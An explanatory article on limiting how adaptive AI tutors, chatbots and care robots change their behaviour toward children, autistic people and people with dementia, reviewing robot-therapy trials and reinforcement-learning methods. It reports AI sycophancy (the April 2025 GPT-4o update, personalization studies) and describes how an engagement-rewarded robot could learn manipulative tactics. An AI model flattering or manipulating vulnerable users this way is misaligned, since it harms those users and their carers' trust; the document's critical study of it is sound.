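# Limits on self-adapting AI behavior toward children, autistic people and people with cognitive impairment

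## Adaptive systems and the users who may need protection from them

An adaptive AI system changes how it behaves toward a person as it learns about them. Examples include tutoring programs, chatbots with memory, companion apps and care robots. Limits on this adaptation matter most for children, autistic people and people with dementia or other cognitive impairments, because some of them find it harder to notice or resist what a system is doing.

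In an invented example, a robot tutor practices arithmetic with a seven-year-old girl. On Monday she gets most of the problems wrong and pushes the tablet away after eight minutes. On Tuesday the robot gives her easier games, praises her more often, and starts by asking about the sick hamster she mentioned on Monday. She stays for twenty minutes. Researchers have built robots that do these things. *On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (Yang, Vindolet and colleagues, 2023) reviews one that adjusted the challenge and feedback in games for autistic children, and another that used memories of earlier sessions to keep a conversation going. These are socially assistive robots, which help people through coaching or conversation rather than physical work. *The ethical issues of social assistive robotics* (Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras Genís, 2021) lists older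 adults, people with dementia and autistic children among their intended users.

Between Monday and Tuesday, the tutor completed one adaptation loop. It recorded that the child answered wrongly, pushed the tablet and played for eight minutes. It then lowered its estimate of her skill, raised its estimate of how likely she was to be frustrated, and chose easier games and more praise. Finally, it scored the result by minutes played, the measure its designers had chosen. This score is called the reward, the number a learning system is designed to increase. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes much the same cycle in social media feeds and chatbots.

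The second step, inferring why a person did something, is guesswork. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, give the example of an older adult who misses a dose of medication. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects, or have refused on purpose, and each calls for a different response. Similarly, a child may push away a tablet computer because the sums are too hard or too dull, or because it is nearly dinner time.

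The loop's earlier adaptations also affect the behavior it observes next. If a child spends Tuesday on easy games with extra praise and asks for easy games on Wednesday, her request may reflect her own taste or the effect of Tuesday's session. Li and colleagues warn against reading repeated choices as proof of a fixed preference.

### Four ways a system can adapt

The simplest way to adapt a system to a user is for a person to change a setting. A parent might set the difficulty to level two, or a user might turn off ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains how to do the latter. Roboticists call a system adaptable if a person makes the change and adaptive if the system makes it itself. Settings alone may not solve the problem, because people do not always prefer to be in charge. In an exercise study that Yang and colleagues summarize, users trusted a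 robot that chose their exercises substantially more than one that let them choose, and they found it warmer and more competent.

A system can also store notes about a user and add them to the language model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process in ChatGPT's memory that goes through many past chats, writes up what matters and keeps it current, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version in an experiment where people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. At the end of each day, a program rewrote a summary of everything the person had said so far, and the researchers added it to the model's instructions for the next day without changing the model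 itself.

A third way is to update a policy for one user. A policy is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Yang and colleagues describe a storytelling robot from 2019 that learned a separate policy for each child. It used the child's answers and facial expressions to choose how complex its sentences should be, and it received a reward when the child learned new words and grammar. The robot used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes actions with higher rewards more likely. The program keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action in each situation. Suppose the estimate for "use a longer sentence" is 0.50 and the next attempt receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward the new reward, to 0.55 (leaving out the part of the calculation that accounts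 for later rewards). After enough updates, robots that started out identical behave differently with different children.

Finally, a company can retrain a model on feedback from many users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT, after training it with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the shift to several changes, including the use of these ratings, that had each looked beneficial on their own. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release, but by then the new behavior had reached users who had never rated a response.

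| Way of adapting | What changes | Whose sessions it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person changes a setting | A stated option | That user's | Change the setting back |
| Stored memory goes into the context | The text the model reads | That user's | Edit or delete the memory |
| The system updates a policy for one user | The learned rule | That user's | Restore an earlier copy |
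| A company retrains the model on many users' feedback | The model's learned weights | Everyone's | Return to an earlier model |

The first two change what goes into the system, and only the last two change what it has learned to do. The difference matters to anyone who has to inspect or reverse a change, because a parent can read a memory summary but not a table of ten thousand estimates.

Whether a model is retrained is a poor guide to how much its behavior changes. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, some retrieved memories, or both, without retraining them. Their measure of sycophancy worsened by 61.7 percent on average, though the exact figure deserves some caution because other language models did much of the scoring and the memories were synthetic. In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das,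 Amballa and colleagues (2026) fed a compact memory to an unchanged model, and on one benchmark it answered more accurately than a model with extra weights trained for the purpose. A rule that covered only retraining would not apply to either method.

Data used to adapt a system to one person can also be used to change the model for everyone. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that the company may use people's content, including memories, to improve its models unless they opt out. It also says that deleting a chat does not delete the memories made from it.

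### Children, autistic people and people with cognitive impairment

A cognitively vulnerable user is someone whose age, condition or situation makes it harder for them to judge or resist a system's influence. Vulnerability varies in degree and depends on the setting, and people dispute who should count as vulnerable. Children, autistic people and people with cognitive impairment have different difficulties, and many people in each group have none that matter for a given system.

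Children are still learning to work out what somebody wants from them, and much of the evidence for this comes from advertising. They understand that a video is meant to sell them something before they understand that it is meant to change what they think and feel, according to the research that *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* draws on. By nine to eleven they can recognize digital persuasion, but *It’s Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* cautions that this may not protect them, because children are more impulsive than adults and more sensitive to reward. The systematic review *Advertising and Young People’s Critical Reasoning Abilities* found seven studies that tested whether understanding an advertisement made young people like the product less, and in five of them it did not. Most of the seven had some risk of bias, and findings about advertisements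 may not apply to tutors. But extra praise from a robot gives a child less to be suspicious of than an advertisement for a product does, and telling her that the robot adapts is probably weak protection.

The other difficulty is simulated feeling. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that uses generative AI to hold conversations. Children hugged it, kissed it and told it they loved it. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad," the toy misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested keeping the fun going. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, noted that the affection might simply be vivid imagination. A sample of 14 children is too small to show how common these behaviors are.

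Young children usually think humans have richer minds than robots do, and *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) found the same pattern. Older children read a robot's social qualities more accurately than younger ones, according to work cited in *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025). But Jayathilake and Ma's review of 35 studies of children using chatbots, *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), identified help that adjusts to the child as one of four things that lead children to treat a chatbot as a person.

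Autistic people vary too much for any single description to fit, and the evidence does not support a general deficit in judgment. Van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, had autistic and non-autistic adults play a computer game that rewarded them for deceiving an opponent and detecting the opponent's deceptions. The autistic players detected deception as often as the others, and more often in complex cases, although they were slower at first. However, Williams, Nicholson and colleagues (2018), in *Can you spot a liar?*, found in one experiment with 216 non-autistic adults that those with more autistic traits were worse at spotting lies, and raised the concern that autistic people might be easier to manipulate.

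*The Brunswik Lens Model* offers a way to reconcile these results. People have to suspect that a statement could be a lie before they can judge whether it is one, and some autistic adults may find that first step harder but have no difficulty with the rest. Others may detect lies as well as non-autistic adults or better. These studies cover only adults judging human liars, so they do not show how an autistic eight-year-old judges a robot that has learned what keeps him playing.

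Some of the risk to autistic users comes from the system's judgment rather than their own. *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (Doğan, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) points out that models trained mostly on non-autistic behavior may treat an autistic person's gaze, tone or wording as a deficit. A robot might interpret averted eyes as discomfort and back away from someone who was enjoying the conversation. This error occurs at the second step of the loop and affects every later step.

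Dementia weakens memory and reasoning, and in its late stages it can take away speech. In *Somebody That I Used to Know*, Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) write that people with dementia are already at high risk of financial abuse and neglect, and may believe a robot is a human being. Complaints are a poor way to detect harm to these users, because a person has to remember how a system behaved before to notice that it has changed, and has to remember the harm and put it into words to report it.

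Intellectual disability can also make it harder to reason about an unfamiliar claim or to report mistreatment, depending on the person and the support around them. But it begins during development, and skills often keep growing with support, whereas people with dementia lose abilities they once had. Limits designed for one condition may therefore not suit the other.

### Why these users need systems that adapt

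Fixed systems often serve these users worst, which is a reason not to forbid adaptation for all of them, even though a ban would be simpler. A spoken medication reminder can work in early dementia, but Kubota and colleagues report that verbal prompts stop working in late-stage dementia, so they built a robot that uses mimicry and people's favorite music to encourage them to eat. A robot that could not switch methods in this way would be useless to its owner after a few years. They also cite a trial in which matching a memory game's difficulty to the player improved performance and enjoyment, and studies in which programs that did not adjust provoked frustration and depression. Reminiscence therapy, in which a person with dementia talks through their own past, cannot start unless the system has some information about that past.

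Children also benefit from adaptive systems. In one study that Yang and colleagues review, Spanish-speaking children learning English from a robot learned more when it ordered the lessons to suit each child's skills. In another, children's interest faded over repeated sessions with an ordinary robot but held up with one that used memories of earlier conversations. The memory feature also made the children's relationship with the robot closer. A teacher would welcome that closeness, but it is also what worries people about companion chatbots.

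### Limits on outputs and limits on change

Most safeguards check one message at a time. An output limit, for example, might prohibit a response from containing insults, dangerous instructions, or sexual content for minors. An adaptation limit restricts how a system's behavior changes over time, including what may change, how far, how fast, and with whose approval.

Over a month, the robot tutor could change how it talks to the seven-year-old in the earlier example. In the first week, it tells her she worked hard. In the second, after easy games have kept her playing, it tells her she is doing brilliantly. In the third, it asks whether the girls at school were mean again, because that question got long answers before. In the fourth, it says it is always happy to listen. Any reviewer would approve each of these sentences. By now she is doing sums well below her starting level, believes she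 is doing brilliantly, and tells the tutor about the trouble at school that she used to take to her mother.

A cap on each step would not have helped much. If the difficulty can fall by at most 2 percent per session, it can still drop to about 55 percent of its original level after thirty sessions (0.98^30). An adaptation limit therefore needs to cap the total change from a fixed starting point.

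*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) describes five stages through which a user's relationship with a conversational AI system can develop. The user first treats the system as a tool, then credits it with thoughts and feelings, and then adjusts their behavior to the role it seems to play. In the fourth stage, emotional attachment spreads into daily life, and in the fifth, the system displaces human relationships. A filter that checks only one turn cannot detect which stage the user is in or which way they are heading.

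It is much less clear how often this happens outside a thought experiment. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested language models as AI companions in 1,300 constructed settings and found that safety risks grew as conversations got longer, but the user personas were artificial. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* comes closer to a real case. In it, the company admits it relied too heavily on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of the model develops over time. Li and colleagues, who make the general argument about accumulating harm, insist that repetition is not harmful in itself. Someone who grows more confident over a month with a tutor has also changed, so an evaluator has to define the bad outcome before looking for it.

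Users' feelings and views about a chatbot can also drift in ways that no limit on adaptation would prevent. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with memory against one that kept nothing from day to day. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and in how competent they thought it was, came more from talking to it every day than from anything it had learned about them. The trial was short and was not about children or people with dementia. But if the same holds for them, some of the protection they need will have to come from limits on how much they use a system, whether or not it adapts.

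## How robots adapt to autistic children, and what the trials found

Researchers began testing robots with autistic children in 2001. In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati review 304 studies up to 2024 and conclude that there is still little evidence of benefits that last or carry over to life outside the sessions. In many of these studies, a person controlled the robot remotely. Robots that change their own behavior as they learn about a child are rarer, but they are the ones relevant to limits on self-adaptation, because their designers had to decide what the robot could change.

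### Kiwi, a robot that learned each child's level

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan et al., 2019) describes a home study of Kiwi, a tabletop robot with an animated face. Seventeen autistic children aged three to seven had Kiwi at home for an average of 41 days. Kiwi introduced itself as a space explorer who needed help getting back to its planet. The child helped by playing arithmetic games on a touchscreen, such as dragging moon rocks into a box or dividing stars between two alien pets. Families turned the robot on when they wanted to play, and no researcher or therapist controlled it.

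The software had five controllers, each for one kind of robot behavior, and a meta-controller that switched them on one at a time.

| Controller | What Kiwi did | How the system chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Told the child it needed help to reach a planet | Fixed |
| Promise | Said they would get there if they finished the day's games | Fixed |
| Instruction | Set a game at one of five levels of challenge | Game at random, level by learning |
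| Feedback | Gave one of five kinds of hint after a mistake | Four by learning, the fifth by a fixed rule |
| Inquiry | Asked open questions about the child's day | Fixed |

The learning happened in the instruction and feedback controllers, which both used Q-learning. The paper's abstract attributes it to the meta-controller, but in the homes the meta-controller only ran the other five controllers in a set order.

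For the level of challenge, the situation was the game and the action was a level from 1 to 5. With ten games and five levels, the system kept a running estimate for each of 50 pairs. The reward equaled the level if the child made five mistakes or fewer, and the negative of the level if the child made more. For example, passing a game at level 4 earned 4 points, and failing it lost 4.

The full Q-learning rule also counts the rewards that may come later:

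Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the current estimate for action a in situation s, r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best estimate in the next situation. The learning rate is α, and the discount γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Clabaugh and colleagues do not report their values for α and γ, so this example uses 0.1 and 0.9. If the estimate for "moon rocks at level 3" is 2.0, the child finishes with two mistakes for a reward of 3, and the best estimate for the next game is 2.5, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 2.0), or 2.325. If the child makes six mistakes instead, the reward is −3 and the estimate drops to 1.725.

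Because Kiwi drew the next game at random, the part of the formula about later rewards adds roughly the same amount to every level, so the choice depends on the average reward at each level. A girl who passes 95 percent of her games at level 3 produces an average reward of 2.7. If she passes only 80 percent at level 5, the average is 3.0, and Kiwi would settle on level 5. Some children would enjoy failing one game in five and others would push the screen away, but the reward doesn't account for this difference.

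Feedback worked in a similar way, with four kinds of hint for each of ten games. The hints ranged from restating the goal to telling the child exactly how many more crystals to drag into the box. The reward favored the least help that kept mistakes down.

### What the designers never let Kiwi learn

The fifth kind of feedback was "Let's try something else," which ended the game. Kiwi gave it only after a child had exceeded the limit of five mistakes. It could not learn to end a game early, or to keep a struggling child playing because she sometimes eventually succeeded.

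Kiwi also could not adjust its disclosures, promises or questions. Clabaugh and colleagues write that disclosures are meant to foster "reciprocity and solidarity," promises to motivate, and questions to improve engagement and trust. A robot that could adjust these by trial and error might learn that a sadder story about its home planet kept a particular boy playing for another ten minutes. Playing time also did not count toward either of Kiwi's rewards.

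The designers split the problem mainly to make the computation manageable and do not present the split as a safeguard, but it still limits how the robot can adapt. The children lost little as a result, since the arithmetic did not depend on Kiwi improving its life story.

### What the children gained, and what the learning cost them

Sixteen of the children took a standard mathematics test at the start and end of their time with Kiwi. Their scores rose by about seven points, or a little over half a standard deviation, on each of two subtests, numerical operations (d = 0.53) and math reasoning (d = 0.54).

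These gains are hard to attribute to adaptation. The study had no comparison group, the children were also in full-time schooling and therapy, and people tend to do better on a test the second time. Two of the families had Kiwi before the personalization software was ready, and their children improved as well. Clabaugh and colleagues note that children improved whether or not the system had found a suitable level for them.

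Kiwi also learned slowly. Levels of challenge took more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, to begin to settle, and the average child had about fourteen sessions. Among the seven children with usable video, those whose levels eventually settled low had been the least engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children played many games that were too hard before Kiwi found the right level. Seven children is a very small sample, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the children who most needed an adaptive system bore most of the burden of training it.

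For some autistic children, a robot's mistakes could do more harm than a few dull games. Baraka, Couto and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sequencing Matters* that a single wrong step by a robot can leave a child unwilling to deal with it again. Starting with a policy learned from other people could reduce the trial and error. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, found that transferring a policy between groups of users made learning much faster. They trained their robot on simulated users and then tried it with six adults, so its value for autistic children is untested. This approach also relies on the new child resembling the people the policy was learned from, which is a shaky assumption for autistic children in particular.

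### Earlier trials, and what they compared

A year before the Kiwi paper, *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) described a Yale study that put a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged six to twelve. Each child played social games with the robot and a caregiver for half an hour a day over 30 days. The games practiced skills such as reading a character's feelings or describing a rocket to someone who could not see it. The robot adapted by making the next game harder if the child got more than 75 percent correct and easier if the child got less than 25 percent correct. Otherwise, it kept the difficulty the same.

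The main outcome was joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and know that they share it. A researcher tested it in ordinary play, without the robot. The nine children in this analysis averaged 16.9 a month before the robot arrived and 15.7 on the day it came. After a month with the robot they averaged 20.9, but 30 days later the average had fallen to 18.2, no longer significantly above the starting point. Scassellati and colleagues give no standardized effect size.

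The flat month beforehand makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after test alone, because it suggests that the children were not improving anyway. But the month with the robot also brought new games and half an hour a day of play with a parent or grandparent. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the robot's contribution from the rest. The contribution of the 25 and 75 percent rule cannot be separated either, and no one compared that rule with a learning system like Kiwi's. Since a parent can understand the rule in a few seconds, there should be evidence that a more complicated method works better before anyone prefers it.

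In *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021) compared three groups of children, 73 in all, aged three to eight. One group received pivotal response treatment, which uses play and a child's own interests to encourage communication, from a therapist. Another received it with a robot's help, and the third had its usual care. Right after treatment, ratings of general social and communication skills did not differ significantly between the groups. Three months later, the group with the robot had gained the most. The comparison isolates the effect of having a robot fairly well, but it leaves open whether a robot that treated every child identically would have worked as well.

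### The newest randomized trials

The largest recent evidence comes from DREAM, a project on robot-enhanced therapy for autistic children that the European Commission funded from 2014 to 2019. Its main results came out in December 2025. HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026) reports two randomized trials by Daniel David and colleagues. In the clinic trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years had twelve sessions of either robot-enhanced or conventional therapy. The other trial tested a simpler setup meant for schools and homes, and its 63 children, with an average age of 5.9 years, had five sessions. Both trials found equivalent outcomes for robot and conventional therapy, though the published summaries give no effect sizes.

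Before these trials, the case for robot therapy rested mostly on small studies that compared children with their own earlier performance. Now there is randomized evidence from 132 children that robot therapy can match a therapist's results on imitation, joint attention and turn-taking. However, the results could be equal because both treatments work or because neither does much, and a comparison with conventional therapy alone cannot show which. The trials also lasted only five sessions, which left little time for either treatment to work.

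The children in the clinic trial were significantly more engaged with the robot, but they learned no more than the comparison group. This is a problem for any system that uses engagement as its reward, because the system could increase engagement without improving the skills it is meant to teach.

Neither trial tested adaptation, because each compared a therapist, who constantly adapts to the child, with a robot supervised by a person who also adapts. A smaller study, *Sally and… Cozmo?* (Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues, December 2025), has the same problem. The researchers trained 14 autistic children to recognize that another person can believe something false. Each child had a period of standard therapy and a period with Cozmo, a cheap toy robot. The children improved more with Cozmo, but the therapist controlled the toy throughout.

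A trial may also overstate a therapy's effect if it compares the therapy with no treatment, as Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) point out in *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*. Their trial, with 65 children who had autism or Down syndrome, used a robot dog as the control for a real one. Similarly, a trial of a robot that adapts needs a control group that uses the same robot with its learning switched off.

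*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a recent meta-analysis, pooled five randomized trials of social and communication skills in 151 autistic children and found no clear benefit from the robots. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations in the robots' favor, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.42. In two of the trials the effect was above one standard deviation, on joint attention in one and gestures in the other. In two more, the robot and comparison groups improved about equally. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new trial would fall, runs from −1.66 to 2.56, so a new trial could strongly favor either group. *Pediatric social robotics in ASD* concludes that in practice these robots mainly hold children's attention and are not yet proven therapies. Groups this small also provide little evidence about rare harms.

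### Testing adaptation itself

The most direct comparison of an adaptive robot with a fixed one took place in a British primary school. In *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) put a small humanoid robot in each of two classrooms for two weeks. The 59 pupils, aged seven and eight, were typically developing. They took turns leaving their lessons for five minutes to sort pictures with the robot on a large touchscreen. The pictures covered times tables they already knew and the Stone Age, which was new to them.

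The robots looked the same apart from the color of their plastic panels. The fixed one moved at a constant speed, phrased what it said as instructions and took every child through the material at the same rate. The personalized one matched its speed and accuracy to the child's, looked back when the child looked at it, used the child's name and spoke in a friendlier way. It also repeated a set of pictures if the child got 65 percent or less of them right, up to three times in all.

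On the Stone Age, Baxter and colleagues report a clear advantage for the personalized robot. They measured it by normalized gain, the share of the available improvement that a child achieves:

g = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

The average was 0.25 with the personalized robot and −0.38 with the fixed one. Neither class made a significant gain on the times tables.

The raw scores are less impressive. The class with the personalized robot went from 73 to 81 percent on the Stone Age test, and the class with the fixed robot went from 76 to 80. The second class's normalized gain is negative even though its average score rose. This can happen because the measure gives heavy weight to small drops by pupils who started with high scores. On a 24-item test, a pupil who goes from 23 correct to 21 scores −2, while one who goes from 12 to 18 scores only 0.5, so a few strong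 pupils doing slightly worse can pull down the average for a whole class.

Each robot was also used in only one class, and each class had its own teacher. Spelling scores rose from 62 to 80 percent in the class with the personalized robot and fell from 65 to 53 percent in the other, although neither robot taught spelling. Baxter and colleagues tentatively suggest that the personalized robot's benefits spread to other work. It seems at least as likely that the scores diverged because of other differences between the classes during those two weeks, which could also explain some of the Stone Age result.

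Even if the advantage is real, the trial doesn't show which of the robot's behaviors produced it. Extra practice on weak topics is good teaching and raises few worries. Using a child's name and returning her gaze might help her learn, or might only make her fonder of the robot. Someone writing a limit on adaptation would want to treat these social behaviors separately from the extra practice.

The nearest equivalent with autistic children is the small study by Baraka and colleagues, in which a robot prompted 11 children to look at a screen. In one mode the robot chose its prompts using a profile of the child, and in another it chose them at random. Each mode had uses and limitations, depending on the goal of the session. A person behind a one-way mirror did part of the adapting by telling the robot whether the child had looked the right way, because the team considered automatic tracking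 too inaccurate for children who move around a lot.

| Study | Children | Comparison | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scassellati and colleagues | 12 autistic | Same children before and after | Joint attention up 5.2 points, partly lost a month later | Neither robot nor adaptation |
| Clabaugh and colleagues | 17 autistic | Same children before | Math scores up about half a standard deviation | Neither robot nor adaptation |
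| van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues | 73 autistic | Same therapy without a robot; usual care | No difference at first, largest gains with the robot at three months | Presence of a robot |
| DREAM clinic trial | 69 autistic | Conventional therapy | Equivalent skills, more engagement | Robot-assisted against conventional delivery |
| DREAM school and home setup | 63 autistic | Standard treatment | Equivalent | Robot-assisted against conventional delivery |
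| Ghiglino and colleagues | 14 autistic | Standard therapy | Larger gains with the robot | Presence of a robot |
| Baxter and colleagues | 59 typically developing | Same robot without personalization | Larger normalized gain on one of two taught topics | A package of adaptation and friendliness |

### Supervised autonomy and the therapist's time

Much early work used a method called Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden operator chooses the robot's every move and the child believes the robot is acting alone. Kiwi, by contrast, had no operator. The DREAM team built a compromise it calls supervised autonomy, in which the robot proposes each action and a therapist can stop it.

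Cameras and depth sensors track the child's gaze, movements and facial expression, and software estimates how engaged the child is and how well the task is going. The robot proposes the next step in a script that therapists have written, or a way to regain the child's attention if it has drifted. The therapist sees the proposal on a screen and can reject it and choose something else before the robot acts. The engineers also developed a way for the robot to learn from these corrections, so the therapist should have less to correct over time.

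Mistakes in reading emotions are a good reason to keep a person at the screen. The DREAM software correctly identified children's facial expressions only 64 percent of the time in realistic conditions, partly because children tend to show several emotions at once. A robot that acted on those readings without supervision would often comfort a happy child or carry on cheerfully with an upset one.

But supervision takes up the time that robots are meant to save. The Yale robot ran for 127 hours in the homes of 12 children without anyone from the research team intervening. If a therapist had approved its actions throughout, that would have been more than ten hours of work per child in a month. David and colleagues present their trials as a step toward reducing the human workload of therapy, but a human therapist supervised the robot, as Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids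 with autism*. Supervised robots would save therapists time only if one therapist could watch several robots, or if someone with less training could watch them, and equivalent outcomes in these trials do not establish that either would be safe. Clabaugh and colleagues made Kiwi autonomous because they consider human control infeasible at the scale of the need.

A robot that learns from its supervisor also builds wrong corrections into its policy. Stolarz and colleagues add that a supervisor may have to stay involved for a long time before the policy is good enough. Language models could make supervision easier. In *The use of the social robot NAO in medical settings*, Biagi, Iani and Biagiotti (2025) describe two versions of a robot they built. Doctors operate one from a console, and in the other a language model turns a doctor's spoken requests into actions and dialogue. The 23 doctors who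 evaluated them found both easy to use, though they had only watched videos. Speaking to a robot is quicker than finding a button, but the doctor still has to be in the room.

A therapist who approves a robot's actions one at a time can miss a gradual drift in its behavior, just as a message filter can. She has a much better chance of noticing than the filter because she knows the child, but only if someone shows her the whole month's actions together.

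People can instead approve changes between sessions. *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* (Rakhymbayeva, Amirova and Sandygulova, 2021) reports on work in Kazakhstan with 11 autistic children, some of whom also had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The researchers tailored each child's sessions using the therapist's judgment and the child's earlier reactions, and the robot itself did not learn. Children stayed engaged over repeated sessions, and were more engaged when the activities were familiar. A robot that learned from engagement alone might well have played the same song every day, whereas a therapist can decide that a child has had enough of it.

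### Eye contact and the dispute over goals

Even under perfect supervision, a robot can pursue a goal that the child would be better off without. The sharpest disagreement about goals is over eye contact. Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati (2025), in *Gaze Behavior During a Long-Term, In-Home, Social Robot Intervention*, went back to the recordings from the Yale home study and found that children turned toward their caregivers more often in the last week than in the first. They treat this as progress toward "appropriate gaze behavior." They explain that therapists often begin with eye contact because of a common belief that more complex social skills depend on it.

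Many autistic people describe eye contact as uncomfortable or painful, and some say they listen better when they look away. In their view, a child who has learned to make eye contact may have learned to hide discomfort for the benefit of others. They would rather have help with things they themselves find difficult, such as making themselves understood or leaving a room that is too loud, and they would like other people to get used to conversation without eye contact.

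Distinguishing eye contact from joint attention resolves part of the disagreement. Baraka and colleagues cite research in which children who shared attention more frequently had better language and social competence, even after the researchers accounted for general cognitive ability. Although this is a correlation, it is a reasonable basis for working on joint attention. It is a much weaker reason to work on eye contact, because a child can follow a pointing finger, or hold up a toy for her father to see, without looking anyone in the eye. The 2018 home study did not separate the two. Its joint attention test included following someone's gaze and responding to a greeting, and its daily survey asked caregivers to rate eye contact, with more counting as better. The researchers did not measure whether the children found eye contact pleasant.

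Encouraging eye contact is riskier when the robot adapts. A fixed program applies the same pressure to every child, and some will ignore it. A robot rewarded for eye contact would learn what makes a particular child comply, and the most effective method might be repeating his name until he looks up. It would also learn from poor measurements. In the Yale recordings, the software identified what caregivers were looking at with 94 percent accuracy and what children were looking at with 88 percent. Its developers had tested its gaze estimates on 15 adults using laptops, and nobody had validated such methods on autistic people or on children.

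Autistic people have had limited say in the goals. When DREAM researchers surveyed 416 people about robots in autism therapy, 85 percent found the robots acceptable, but the project singled out parents, therapists and teachers. David and colleagues did consult children, as well as parents and teachers, when they designed their trials. Autistic adults could say which parts of their own childhood therapy were worth having, but Ramnauth and colleagues note in their review that researchers have done comparatively little work with them.

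Teaching a different subject, such as counting, avoids most of the problem. Few people object to a robot that teaches a five-year-old to count, and a child can count correctly while looking at the floor. However, one of Kiwi's games asked children to name aliens' emotions from their facial expressions.

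## Adapting to people with dementia, whose abilities change

Dementia progresses over months or years, at a pace that is hard to predict for any one person, and abilities also rise and fall within a single day. What a robot has learned about a person with dementia may therefore be wrong a few months later, or even later the same day. By contrast, a child who learns to count from a robot can usually still count a year later, so the robot can build on what it knows about her.

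### Three assumptions that fail

Kubota and colleagues argue that most methods for personalizing a robot may not suit people with dementia, although these methods have worked in stroke rehabilitation and in teaching social skills to children. Dementia undermines the assumptions the methods make about the user, the learning process and the people nearby.

Most methods assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay the same. Many people with dementia experience "sundowning," in which confusion, anxiety and agitation increase late in the day. Suppose a man prefers music to conversation on 20 percent of mornings and 80 percent of evenings. A robot that ignores the time of day will estimate that he wants music half the time, which is wrong for both mornings and evenings. It could keep separate estimates for each, but each would have only half the data. Valentine, Šabanović and colleagues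 (2026) point out in *From Long-Term HRI to Dementia Care* that data are already scarce because sessions with cognitively impaired users are shorter and their behavior can vary more.

Abilities do not always decline. *Methods for Robot Behavior Adaptation for Cognitive Neurorehabilitation* (Kubota and Riek, 2021) reports that up to 40 percent of people with mild cognitive impairment, a state between normal aging and dementia, eventually return to normal. If a robot's design assumed steady decline, that assumption would be wrong for many of them.

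Many methods also assume that the system is free to learn by trial and error. A new robot has no information about its owner, which engineers call the cold start problem, so it often learns by taking some actions at random and recording the results. When Kiwi chose the wrong level, an autistic child got an arithmetic game that was too hard or too easy. A wrong guess about how much noise or touch a person with dementia can tolerate could distress her, and she may be unable to explain why.

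Changing abilities make this problem worse. If the owner's needs stayed the same, the robot could experiment for a few weeks and then stop. Because her needs change, it has to keep experimenting for as long as she has it, or rely on what it learned when she was less impaired. Training the robot on simulated users first would reduce the guesswork, but Valentine and colleagues note that nobody has tested such methods with cognitively impaired people. Clinicians can also program a robot directly, as they do with JESSIE, a tabletop robot from Kubota's laboratory that coaches people with mild cognitive impairment.

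Other methods avoid random trials by learning from an expert. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a therapist's goals from her actions. This assumes that the expert has time to teach it. In dementia care, the expert is often a spouse or adult child who is already exhausted. Valentine and colleagues describe a system, CARESSER, that learned individual policies from therapists' demonstrations in a two-week study with 22 participants. Dementia lasts for years, and somebody would have to repeat the demonstrations as the person changed. Caregivers' lack of time is also one reason Kubota and colleagues want robots that can adapt without help.

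### How a running average falls behind

Suppose a woman plays a memory game with a robot three times a week. The robot tracks her performance with a running average, which it updates after each session:

new average = old average + 0.1 × (latest score − old average)

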